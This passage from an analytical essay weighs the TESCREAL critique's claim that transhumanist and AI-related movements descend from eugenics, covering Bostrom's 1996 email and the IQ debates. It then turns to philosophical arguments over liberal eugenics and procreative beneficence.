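| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, helped by technology and free markets | In 1996 leading figures on its mailing list ranked races by intelligence |
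| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon cause a complete break in history | Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the threats to humanity |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out to build a "transhuman AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI | Members prize high IQ, and some cite the writer Charles Murray on race and intelligence |
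| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | One of its main organisations tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter more than almost anything happening today | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

Only the first row is about ancestry. Most of the others are about what members said or did, so they belong with the evidence for prejudice. Goertzel's plan for a machine successor has nothing to do with who has children. Bostrom's remark about massacres is chilling, but he was comparing losses of life with the loss of humanity's whole future, not discussing heredity.

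Some of the ideologies can be traced back to others. The Extropy Institute was the first organised transhumanist group, and one of its members coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991. Yudkowsky was active in those circles in the 1990s. In 2000 he founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong. Bostrom was also an Extropian before he laid the groundwork for longtermism.

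The claim of descent from eugenics is weakest for effective altruism. The movement began with work on global poverty and owes much of its moral outlook to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in the 1970s that people in rich countries should give far more to save strangers from famine. Many effective altruists later began to worry about AI, but this does not give the movement eugenic origins.

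Gebru more or less grants this in the Truthdig conversation. She says that the "REAL" part of the acronym, meaning rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, "does not have to be transhumanist". She thinks all seven share an urge to maximise some measure of value. Torres agrees that utilitarianism has had a huge influence on them. But Jeremy Bentham published his utilitarian theory in 1789, more than thirty years before Galton was born. If maximising is what the seven have in common, they have a source that is older than eugenics and separate from it.

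Another problem is that even a perfect genealogy would not settle whether an idea is true or good. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. Fisher developed some of his statistics while studying heredity, and medical researchers rightly still use his methods despite his eugenics. Similarly, Huxley's views on sterilisation are no evidence of whether a drug that improved memory would be worth taking.

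Still, if people adopt ideas from a movement that ranked human beings by intelligence, it makes sense to check whether they have adopted the ranking too. Gebru and Torres claim to have checked and found the same attitudes today. Their fifth premise is therefore the real answer to the objection from origins, and it needs its own evidence.

### Shared beliefs or a shared conversation?

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 essay by the writer Ozy Brennan in the magazine *Asterisk*, is the best-known reply. Brennan thinks the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, but both assume that AI will largely decide the future, that human minds are not unique, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree on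 nearly everything important, such as voting and equality before the law.

Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work in technology have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. So you can't assume that someone who belongs to one of these groups shares the beliefs of the others.

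This is a good objection to the way Torres often talks. In the Truthdig conversation, they call the bundle "kind of a cohesive entity" that has lasted since the late 1980s. That is a much larger claim than saying the acronym saved space. Gebru and Torres are more careful in the paper. In a passage Jaiswal quotes, they acknowledge that some people who want to build AGI hold none of these beliefs, though they still see the ideologies as driving the race to build it. They can therefore accept that members disagree, provided that the people who set the goals and fund the work share enough of the outlook.

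The critics have decent evidence of overlap among the people in these movements. Bostrom belonged to several of them, and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Truthdig reports that Andreessen for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". He may have been joking, but he evidently didn't mind being grouped with the others.

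Brennan also defends the communities against Torres's warning that people who believe paradise is at stake can justify terrible acts. Brennan answers that the communities have mostly done ordinary things, such as raising money, advising governments and talking to journalists. Philosophers invent repugnant thought experiments to test their principles but seldom act on the conclusions. Brennan admits that effective altruists and rationalists are unusual in acting on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger", but sees little sign that they have acted on the extreme ones.

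Brennan points out that Torres also hopes for a very different society. Torres has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care. That may be a fair question for Torres, but it has no bearing on whether their account of transhumanism is right. A more useful reply to the fourth premise, about utopia and apocalypse, is that hopes of a perfect future are too common to identify anyone as a eugenicist. First-wave eugenicists had such hopes, and Galton wrote a novel about a utopia that tested people before letting them have children, but socialists and many Christians have had them too.

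Brennan's essay barely addresses the eugenics charge. It mentions gene selection once and leaves out Bostrom's email, the interest in IQ and the citations of Murray. Brennan mostly discusses Torres, explaining that Torres has written far more than Gebru. A reader could accept everything Brennan says about bundling and still think the prejudice is real.

James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh objected on political grounds in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They accuse Gebru and Torres of conspiracy thinking for using the acronym to present loosely connected and often quarrelling groups as a single hidden force behind AI. They also say the acronym leaves out progressive futurists, who want advanced technology combined with equality and public provision. Hughes has argued for that combination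 for many years.

The conspiracy label is too strong. A conspiracy theory usually depends on secret co-ordination, whereas most of the ties that Gebru and Torres describe are public, including grants, company investments, shared offices and conference speeches. Their account may exaggerate how united these people are, but readers can check it. A better criticism is that they omit left-wing futurists, whose views show that someone can want to transform human beings without wanting rule by billionaires. But left-wing futurists can hold eugenic ideas too. Muller and Haldane were both on the left and hoped to improve human heredity.

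Critics can also point to what many members of these communities openly support. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that support for liberal eugenics in the communities is real. Someone who considers parental choice of genes to be eugenics can base the accusation on the Berkeley Genomics Project's stated aims, without relying on the acronym, the genealogy or any hidden motive. The remaining question is whether the practice is wrong, and there Gebru and Torres would need to say more about consent.

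### Bostrom's email

The most damaging piece of evidence for the fifth premise is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. In a discussion of how bluntly one should speak, he wrote as an example that black people are "more stupid" than white people, and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said that he meant average IQ, and that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He then used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would hear such a sentence.

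Torres found the email and asked others on the list whether it was genuine. Bostrom heard about this and published an apology on 9 January 2023, before Torres had written about the discovery. Torres described these events two weeks later in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig.

Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quotes Bostrom as saying that he completely repudiates "this disgusting email", that using the slur was "repulsive", and that the email did not represent his views "then or now". He also said he had apologised almost immediately in 1996. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair and said it can lead to differences in cognitive ability. On whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, he said that this was not his field and that he would leave the question to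 people with more relevant knowledge.

The apology has an obvious weakness. He wrote in the email that he thought the sentence was true, so it is difficult to see how the email failed to represent what he believed at the time. He also didn't use the apology to say that the claim was false or unsupported. Torres finds it "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that he still believes it. That goes too far, because people decline to answer questions for many reasons, including ignorance and legal advice. The email shows what he was willing to assert at 23, but his later belief is uncertain.

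Oxford investigated the matter. The chair of the philosophy faculty's board told students that she was "appalled and upset" by the email, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Nick Bostrom*. The investigation ended on 10 August 2023, and Bostrom (2023) added its outcome to the apology on his website. The investigators told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that they thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose which passage to quote, but it is a clear finding in his favour, and Torres could not have considered it in an essay written seven months earlier.

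In the same apology, Bostrom wrote that he does not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. He said he favours giving parents wide choice over matters such as the genetic screening of IVF embryos, which some bioethicists call eugenics in a broader sense. Readers therefore do not need to infer his position on enhancement from the email.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, the same month the *First Monday* paper appeared. Bostrom was its founding director from 2005 until the closure, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The email scandal probably made things worse for the institute, but its conflict with the philosophy faculty was much older. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, more than two years before the email became public, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining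 contracts.

One man's email is weak evidence about seven movements, but it is slightly stronger because Globaia reports that other leading figures on the 1996 list also ranked races by intelligence. Some members worried that the press would brand them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". It is unclear whether they objected to the views or only to the publicity. The list was an early meeting place for people who later became influential, and at least some of them treated racial ranking as a normal topic.

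By 2023 the reaction was quite different. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned what Bostrom had written. On the EA Forum, *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* includes a reader's complaint that the apology read like damage control and that Bostrom might still hold the views "to some degree". The forum's *Bostrom apology* lists a post called "Does EA understand how to apologize for things?" with a score of 151, and Habiba Banu's personal response to the apology with a score of 231. Experienced users' votes carry more weight, so these scores don't show how many people voted, and other members defended Bostrom. But a movement that broadly shared the email's attitudes would not have responded like this.

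### "Dysgenic" pressures

Early eugenicists feared "dysgenic" trends, in which people they considered inferior would have more children and gradually lower the quality of the population. Bostrom used the word in his 2002 paper on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Torres quotes his remark that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated "in some places", and that over a long time we might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that others have also criticised the passage as eugenicist.

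Immediately after the lines that Torres quotes, Bostrom's paper plays down the danger. It notes that IQ scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century. It adds that genetic engineering may soon let parents choose traits linked to intelligence, and that natural evolution is too slow to have much effect before other developments make the question irrelevant. Torres's essay omits these sentences, which makes Bostrom sound much more alarmed than he was.

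The full passage still gives Torres some support. Bostrom took an old eugenic worry seriously enough to list it, and one of his reasons for dismissing it was that parents would soon be able to select for intelligence. He said nothing about race, but Torres thinks the racial meaning is "not hard to see" because white people were having fewer children than other groups at the time. A later chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg supports Torres somewhat better. It repeats the claim about IQ and fertility and cites three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which directly discusses differences between white and non-white people. Citing a paper for one finding does not mean endorsing the rest of it, although a careful author would have said so here.

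Torres also quotes similar remarks by other people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger among rationalists and effective altruists, wrote that "dysgenics is real", by which he meant that educated people have fewer children and that the genes associated with intelligence may become rarer. He also thought this was happening too slowly to be a disaster, in all probability. Yudkowsky remarked in 2019 that IQ scores in Norway were falling, and that neither immigration nor dysgenic reproduction could explain the fall because it appeared within families. Torres presents this as another example of the attitude, but Yudkowsky was rejecting the dysgenic explanation, so the remark shows only that he thought it worth ruling out.

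A more telling example is from 2012, when someone invited Yudkowsky to design a eugenics programme and "be creative", and he drew up a ten-part plan. It included taxing or paying parents according to how much their child could be expected to cost or benefit society. The question was hypothetical and he did not call for anyone to carry out the plan, but it resembles the incentives that Singapore's government offered in the 1980s.

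### IQ and Charles Murray

Gebru and Torres argue that the communities' "obsession with IQ can be traced back to first-wave eugenicists". The claim has some basis, but Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first practical intelligence test in Paris in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. American eugenicists such as Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman then adapted it to rank people and to identify the "feeble-minded". Eugenicists were largely responsible for making IQ a measure of a person's overall quality, though a psychologist can use the test without sharing their aims.

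The strongest evidence about a movement as a whole comes from effective altruism. Carla Cremer, a former member, described a score called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value") that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. It was meant to estimate how much good a person might eventually do. Someone with an average IQ of 100 would lose points, and only people with an IQ above 120 could earn them. The score gave the highest values to people who worked on AI and low values to those who worked on poverty or climate change.

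An organisation designed the PELTIV score, so nobody can dismiss it as one man's youthful opinion. It also ranked individuals using IQ, on which half the population scores below 100. But it had nothing to do with race or reproduction, and employers and universities routinely rank applicants by ability. PELTIV looks worse than an entrance exam because its name suggests a measure of a person's whole value to the future.

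Torres also cites the communities' regard for Charles Murray. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Murray and Richard Herrnstein argued that differences in intelligence explain much of why some Americans succeed and others don't, and that genes probably account for part of the gap between the average IQ scores of black and white Americans. Geneticists have not found evidence that establishes the second claim, and many scholars regard it as scientific racism.

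People cited Murray in different ways. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu used *The Bell Curve* as a source for links between IQ and problems such as poverty, crime and dropping out of school. These correlations are a separate matter from race, though Sandberg and Savulescu could have found them in a less tainted book. The mathematician Olle Häggström praised Murray as "wise and sane" after hearing him interviewed by Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster. Harris said that one would expect average IQ to differ between racial groups on the basis of "sheer biology". Torres criticizes several leading longtermists for later appearing on Harris's podcast, but agreeing to an interview shows little more than a wish to reach his listeners.

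Alexander's case is more serious. In a leaked email he wrote that "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ for genetic reasons in traits such as intelligence, was "probably partially correct". He asked the recipient never to tell anyone he had said so. The email is good evidence of what an influential writer privately thought. It also suggests that public statements may understate how common the belief is, because people who hold it have reason to hide it, but one email can't show by how much.

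The charge of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, needs different evidence. Torres cites *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1985 book in which Singer and Helga Kuhse argued that parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Many disabled people regard this as a judgement that their lives are worth less. Singer and Kuhse based their argument on suffering and on the claim that a newborn has no sense of its own future, not on improving heredity. Yet someone who objects to eugenics because it treats some lives as not worth living has the same reason to object to their book.

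The transhumanists' official statements contradict the charge. Bostrom wrote in "Transhumanist Values" that racism and sexism are unacceptable, and the World Transhumanist Association condemned both the coercion of the old eugenics and its assumptions about race and class. Torres does not believe these statements, and Bostrom's email gives some reason for doubt. But Torres's evidence is a series of quotations from more than twenty years, mostly from prominent men and chosen because they were shocking. The quotations establish that several influential people held or tolerated hereditarian views about race, but it would take a survey of many ordinary members to establish that such views are "widespread".

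### From transhumanism to the AI companies

The argument's last claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Globaia gives considerable evidence about how that race began. In 2007, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI, a term Shane Legg had suggested. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and they approached Thiel for money at his house after the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI that grew out of Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, another donor to AI safety work, also backed the company.

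Similar people funded DeepMind's rivals. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, later gave OpenAI $30 million. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within about a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the most famous effective altruist donor, supplied $500 million of that through his companies.

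Without these believers and their money, the race would probably have started later or looked different. But they explain less about why it continues. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was far larger than any of these early sums, and a software company can want a successful product without believing in a posthuman future. Gebru acknowledges something like this when she says that longtermism appeals to billionaires because it doesn't require them to stop being billionaires.

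People who fear AGI are a difficult case for the theory. Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", because warnings about a dangerous AGI have repeatedly led people to try to build a safer one. Musk fits this description well, since he signed a public letter in 2023 asking for a pause and founded a new AI company a few months later. Yudkowsky is a much weaker fit. His early work helped attract money and attention to AGI, but he now wants governments to stop anyone from building it. Brennan thinks he and Torres disagree mainly about the factual question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction within a few decades. If it is quite likely, someone who cared only about people alive today would also want to prevent it, without needing longtermism.

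Even if transhumanists did start the race, calling it eugenics requires a further argument. Building a machine does not affect who has children or which children are born. Gebru sees a connection in Goertzel's hope of creating posthumans "that are not even human", because he wants something superior to replace us. That is a reasonable moral objection to his plan, but it stretches the word "eugenics" a long way. Embryo selection and germline editing are much closer to the original meaning, though the paper discusses them less than it discusses the AI companies.

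The paper's practical criticisms of AGI depend much less on history. Gebru and Torres say that engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, since nobody has specified what it is for. Meta, for example, withdrew the public demonstration of its Galactica model after three days because users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense about science. Gebru and Torres also object to the low pay of workers who label disturbing material for AI companies, and to the environmental damage from very large models. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, treats the eugenic ideology as the cause of these harms, but companies seeking profit could have caused all of them without that ideology.

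Scholars who have taken up the critique since then have mostly used parts of it. Jaiswal is sympathetic and credits the paper with exposing the ideologies beneath current debates about AI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres among the researchers who dispute the motives and values behind AGI, but emphasizes that the term has no agreed definition. Dunér's history (2025) supports Gebru and Torres on Huxley's importance to transhumanism but does not draw their conclusion about eugenics.

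## Does voluntary choice make enhancement different from eugenics?

Most defenders of enhancement answer the charge of eugenics by pointing to consent. They say that officials once decided who could have children, whereas parents would now choose traits for themselves. This oversimplifies the history, because Graham's sperm bank forced nobody and Singapore's government relied mainly on rewards. In a stronger version of the reply, philosophers argue that enhancement differs from eugenics mainly because no single authority decides what a good human being is like.

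### Agar's liberal eugenics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar set out this version in a 1998 article, "Liberal Eugenics", and then in a 2004 book. He thinks the old eugenicists went wrong by having the state breed citizens to one ideal. A liberal state takes no side on what makes a life good. It lets parents bring up a child as a Catholic or a violinist, and Agar wants it to let them make genetic choices too. Parents disagree about which traits are worth having, so he expects their choices to produce many kinds of people. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, had imagined a similar arrangement in 1974, a "genetic supermarket" in which customers rather than planners would decide what future humans are like.

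Agar's main argument compares genes with upbringing. Parents already try to make their children healthier and cleverer through food, schools and music lessons, and few people think this is wrong. Agar argues that if parents may produce a trait by changing a child's surroundings, they may also produce it by changing the child's genes, provided the method is safe. By the same reasoning, parents may not use genes to do something that would be wrong to do through upbringing.

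According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agar would permit only changes that help a child whatever life the child later chooses, and that do not strengthen prejudice. He would let parents choose hearing over deafness but not the reverse. When two Deaf women looked for a deaf sperm donor, he thought they had reduced their child's real freedom. He decided against letting parents in a racist society choose lighter skin to spare a child some suffering, because the practice would reinforce the racism. He also sees no duty to enhance. He suggests that an IQ of 160 is not obviously better for a child than a more moderate one if the higher IQ would mean fewer social opportunities.

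Agar's scheme is very different from Laughlin's model sterilisation law. Under Agar's scheme, no official decides which families are fit, and parents who don't want to make genetic choices can have children as they always have.

Liberal eugenicists also say that the old movement's science was "hopelessly wrong" and that theirs is sound. This is the weaker half of their case. One of Agar's own examples was 5-HTTLPR, a genetic marker that researchers then associated with a cheerful temperament. Much larger studies have since found no clear link between the marker and depression. Even sound science would not have made compulsory sterilisation acceptable.

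### Savulescu's duty to have the best child

Agar says that parents may enhance their children, but Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher, says that they should. In 2001 he proposed a principle he called "procreative beneficence". Under this principle, a couple who could have any of several children should pick the one likely to have the best life, based on what they can find out. If two are tied for the best, the couple may pick either. Sparrow (2007) quotes the principle in full in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*.

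Savulescu argues for the principle in roughly these steps:

1. A couple has two IVF embryos. Tests find nothing wrong with one of them and a predisposition to asthma in the other. The couple should choose the one without the predisposition.
2. Their reason has nothing to do with the label "disease". Asthma matters because it makes a life go worse.
3. Traits that are not diseases, such as a poor memory, can also make a life go worse, sometimes by more than mild asthma does.
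4. Couples should therefore use whatever genetic information they have about those traits too, including intelligence.

The duty Savulescu describes is to bring about the better of two possible lives. It is impersonal, meaning that, unlike most parental duties, it is not owed to the child. If the couple picks the embryo with the predisposition, the child who is born has lost nothing, because the other embryo would have become a different person. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

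Savulescu does not want the law to enforce his principle. Friends and doctors may try to persuade a couple, but the couple may refuse, and he compares his "should" to the one in "you should stop smoking". He would allow selection for intelligence even if it increased social inequality. Savulescu and Kahane (2009) later stated the principle more cautiously in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life*, saying that couples have "a significant moral reason" to select the child with the best prospects. They judge those prospects by expected well-being in the person's circumstances, and give no special weight to being biologically normal.

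The asthma case is persuasive because the two embryos are otherwise alike. Real embryos differ in many ways, and each has its own mix of good and bad prospects. Someone can agree that a known risk of asthma should break a tie without agreeing that parents can rank embryos by how well their whole lives will go.

### What transhumanists say about eugenics

The official transhumanist position combines Agar's permission with a mild form of Savulescu's duty. The Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom wrote up for the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, includes the question of whether transhumanists advocate eugenics. Bostrom takes the word to mean the movement before the Second World War that sterilised people against their will and encouraged favoured groups to breed. He rejects its coercion and prejudices, and he also thinks selective breeding would be too slow to achieve anything that mattered.

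The same entry defends the right of parents to decide whether and how to reproduce, including by screening embryos to improve the odds of a healthy, happy and talented child. Bostrom adds that one can argue parents have a moral responsibility to use such methods once they are safe and effective, just as they have a responsibility to find good medical care for a sick child. He leaves that judgement to each parent's conscience and thinks the law should step in only in extreme cases, such as a parent wanting a change that would clearly harm the child. He also thinks governments could reasonably subsidise genetic services that help people have healthy children.

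George Dvorsky, writing in 2007 for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, answered the charge of eugenics by arguing that a state that bans enhancement also enforces one vision of humanity and overrides parents' wishes, much as the authoritarian eugenicists did. The comparison is weak because a ban on a genetic procedure leaves people free to have children, a freedom that sterilisation permanently removes. But he is right that a ban needs its own justification.

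### The word and the practice

Bostrom's answer depends on a narrow definition of eugenics. The Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of enhancement technologies, notes in *Advocates for transhuman* that some transhumanists similarly reject the word as authoritarian, while others want to rehabilitate it and treat the Nazi crimes as a perversion of a good idea. Benson-Tilsen takes neither position and, in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, looks for a different ideology to guide the new technologies.

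An attempt to rehabilitate eugenics caused a row among bioethicists. In 2018 the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly published "Defending eugenics", the paper in which he worried about career women who adopt or keep pets instead of having children. People organised petitions against it, and activists called for his dismissal. Another philosopher, Robert Wilson, replied in "Eugenics Undefended" that anyone who defends eugenics in print should pay attention to its actual history and the scholarship on it. Anomaly then joined Agar, Peter Singer and three others in a response, *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* (Veit et al., 2021), which considers a definition that covers any decision meant to improve the genetic heritage of a child, a community or humanity.

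By that definition, almost everyone supports some eugenics. Many pregnant women test for Down syndrome, and some countries ban marriage between cousins partly because their children are more likely to have genetic disorders. Clinics offer counselling to ethnic groups with a high risk of Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood. Veit and colleagues compare selecting an embryo to avoid a serious cognitive disability with giving up heavy drinking during pregnancy. An EA Forum post, *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, makes the blunter claim that "We are all eugenicists".

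Veit and colleagues advise saying which practice one means and then arguing about whether it is right. They would keep the word "eugenics" because it "breeds caution", but they don't accept it as a substitute for a moral argument. They also borrow Agar's distinction between what is essentially wrong and what is "morally problematic". Slavery is essentially wrong because it has no acceptable form, while eugenics in the wide sense is morally problematic because it includes both good and bad practices. They point out that people condemn Hitler's involuntary "euthanasia" programme, but many accept voluntary euthanasia.

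This is sound advice, and it exposes a mistake in a familiar argument:

1. Choosing embryos for intelligence is eugenics.
2. Eugenics was a grave wrong.
3. Choosing embryos for intelligence is therefore a grave wrong.

The first premise is true only if "eugenics" has its broad meaning, and the second is true only if it refers to the sterilisation laws and the killings. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

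Defenders make the same mistake in reverse when they argue that prenatal testing is eugenics and that, because nearly everyone accepts it, nobody can object to eugenics. A person can consistently approve of testing for Tay-Sachs and disapprove of selecting for IQ. Others define eugenics as coercion and conclude that enhancement is harmless because parents would choose it freely, but a practice that isn't eugenics can still be wrong for some other reason.

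Veit and colleagues partly share the problem they describe. Their examples are mostly about parents trying to avoid illness in their own child. Anomaly also worried about which adults were having children, which was the central worry of the old eugenics movement, and the popularity of prenatal testing does not support that worry. Wilson's demand for more attention to history is reasonable here.

Dropping the word "eugenics" also has risks. Frederick Osborn, a former president of the American Eugenics Society, wrote in 1968 that eugenic goals would be easier to reach under another name. The safest course is to describe a practice without the label and see whether the objection to it still makes sense. Several critics of liberal eugenics have objections that still make sense without the label.

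### Levin on persuasion and private duty

Susan Levin, a philosopher at Smith College, thinks transhumanists make their case easier by choosing the Nazis as their comparison. In *Creating a Higher Breed* she compares them instead with British and American eugenicists. Many of these eugenicists hoped to persuade people to do their duty, and the British in particular emphasised voluntary measures. Muller wrote in 1935 that "our obligation becomes clear and compelling" once we consider what his plan would do for children, and Levin compares this with Savulescu's principle. If eugenicists also appealed to parents' consciences, the absence of state force does not fully separate enhancement from eugenics.

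She finds many other parallels. Galton said in 1904 that people could do "providently, quickly, and kindly" what nature does blindly, and transhumanists also want to replace natural selection with deliberate design. Herbert Brewer thought our descendants might be as superior to us as we are to apes, and transhumanists have made almost the same comparison. Both eugenicists and transhumanists give priority to raising intelligence and making people more co-operative. These resemblances are striking, but they don't prove much by themselves, because many others, such as schoolteachers, also want people to be cleverer and kinder.

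Levin makes a more serious argument in *Playing to lose*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog. She observes that transhumanists emphasise personal choice when they deny a link with eugenics, but appeal to overall welfare when they argue that people ought to enhance, drawing comparisons with vaccines and seatbelt laws. Governments often make such public-health measures compulsory, and in *Buck v. Bell* the Supreme Court used compulsory vaccination as a precedent for sterilising Carrie Buck.

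Some passages Levin quotes are hard to reconcile with a defence based on freedom. Savulescu wrote in 2005 that failing to improve a child's capacities harms the child just as a toxic substance that stunted those capacities would. If that were true, it would be odd for the law to ignore the harm. In 2008 he and Ingmar Persson argued that if scientists ever developed safe ways to improve people's moral character, everyone should have to use them, as with education or fluoride in the water. They wanted to prevent a few people from destroying humanity with modern weapons.

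A defender can reply that a moral duty need not be a legal one. Most people think it is wrong to betray a friend's confidence, but hardly anyone thinks it should be illegal. Even someone who cares only about overall welfare can oppose state control of reproduction, because governments have used that power so badly. Levin also groups her opponents too broadly. She uses "transhumanist" for all present advocates of radical enhancement, whether or not they accept the name, so some of the contradictions she finds are between different writers. In one passage she quotes, Bostrom says that the wider benefits of cognitive enhancement might justify encouraging and subsidising it, which falls far short of requiring it.

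The reply does not fully defend Savulescu, who has argued for both of the contradictory positions. His case shows that someone can sincerely favour voluntary choice in ordinary times and abandon it when humanity's survival seems to be at risk. People who support enhancement-first proposals believe it is at risk now. The supporters discussed so far do not call for compulsion, but an appeal to freedom is more reassuring if its author also says that an emergency would not override it.

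### Sparrow on one standard for every child

Robert Sparrow, also an Australian philosopher, argues against the duty itself. He thinks Savulescu switches between two meanings of "should". Parents who value a trait obviously have some reason to choose an embryo that has it, but it is much less plausible that they do wrong by choosing another. Nobody blames parents for failing to teach a child English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, or for spending some of their income on themselves.

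Sparrow argues that a duty to have the best child would leave no room for the variety that liberal eugenicists promise, because "best" means the top of a single ranking. If scientists could identify the embryo with the best possible genes, every couple would have a duty to implant a clone of it, and the resulting world of identical babies would look much like the one eugenicists of the 1930s dreamed of.

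Sparrow also doubts that anyone can say what the best life is, and he considers four ways to measure it. If pleasure counts, parents should choose the embryo with the most favourable brain chemistry. If satisfied desires count, they should look for genes that suppress ambition and curiosity, because people who want little are easily satisfied. A list of real goods such as love, wisdom and beauty is more plausible, but nobody knows how much wisdom makes up for a lack of love. Counting a child's future options does not work either, because a body suited to riding racehorses is unsuited to professional basketball.

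Where employers and police treat dark-skinned people badly, a fair-skinned child can expect an easier life, so under the principle, parents should have the fair-skinned child. Savulescu answers that people should fight racism through social reform, not through reproduction. Sparrow replies that each couple would still have a duty to help make the minority disappear, and he sees no reason to expect racism to weaken as the minority shrinks.

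Sparrow argues that the duty to enhance could also bring back state involvement. If parents who decline to enhance their children are doing wrong and imposing costs on other taxpayers, a government has at least some reason to intervene. It could use subsidies and publicity campaigns without forcing anyone.

*A Not-So-New Eugenics* (Sparrow 2011) extends the argument to John Harris, a British philosopher who also believes in a duty to enhance. Women live longer than men on average, so such a duty might require parents to choose girls. Harris tried to avoid this by appealing to the good of society or the species. Sparrow's rejoinder, *Fear of a Female Planet*, argues that this appeal brings back the old habit of judging individuals by their usefulness to society.

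The 2009 version of procreative beneficence answers some of these objections. Couples may weigh a moral reason against other reasons, and wanting a child who is genetically their own is a strong reason not to implant a stranger's clone. The best prospects also depend on circumstances, so a talent that is valuable in one family may do little for a child in another. Savulescu and Kahane let couples choose freely between lives that are equally good. They add that parents compare possible lives all the time, such as when they choose a school. The bioethicist Inmaculada de Melo-Martín objects that those parents are comparing two futures for one child rather than two different children.

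The weaker form of the principle does not require identical babies, but it also does not show that parents who ignore it do wrong. It therefore adds little to Agar's view that parents may enhance their children if they wish. Sparrow's argument works well against a duty to produce the best child but does little to challenge that permission.

### Duster on choices that add up

Agar's permission faces a different difficulty. In his 1990 book *Backdoor to Eugenics*, the American sociologist Troy Duster warned that eugenics could return through screening programmes and private medical decisions, without any law or dictator. Parents worry that their child will fall behind. They also share the prejudices of the people around them and listen to the same doctors. If most of them choose alike, the population may end up looking as if someone had planned it.

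Prenatal testing suggests how this could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which 80 to 90 per cent of parents ended a pregnancy after tests had identified certain disorders. Genetic counsellors try not to steer their clients, but some scholars think complete neutrality is impossible. Other pressure has been more open, as when some American judges offered women long-acting contraception as a condition of probation. The women could say no, but a choice between contraception and prison is not free in the way that liberal eugenicists intend. A critic in The New Atlantis argues that transhumanists can oppose state coercion and still leave coercive pressures in place.

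The obvious answer is that the combined effect of parents' choices is not wrong just because it is large. Ashkenazi Jewish communities have made Tay-Sachs much rarer by testing prospective parents, and very few people regret it. Critics have to show that parents were pressured, that prejudice shaped their choices, or that other people were harmed. Disability activists say that screening often involves all three.

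Liberal eugenicists also propose legal limits, like Agar's rule against selecting for lighter skin. Sparrow thinks this leaves them in a dilemma. If parents are free to choose, social pressure may lead most of them to make the same choices. If the law restricts parents, the state is once again influencing what kinds of people are born.

The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because a state that forbids a few options leaves far more variety than one that prescribes an ideal. People already accept this difference in upbringing, where the law forbids beating children but does not put the government in charge of their characters. Still, the limits have to work. In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a reply to a later article by Sparrow, Savulescu argues that good regulation could make genetic enhancement fairer and even correct natural inequalities. That is possible,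 but it requires governments to act wisely over a long period, and part of the original reply's appeal was that it seemed to avoid this requirement.

### Habermas on the designed child

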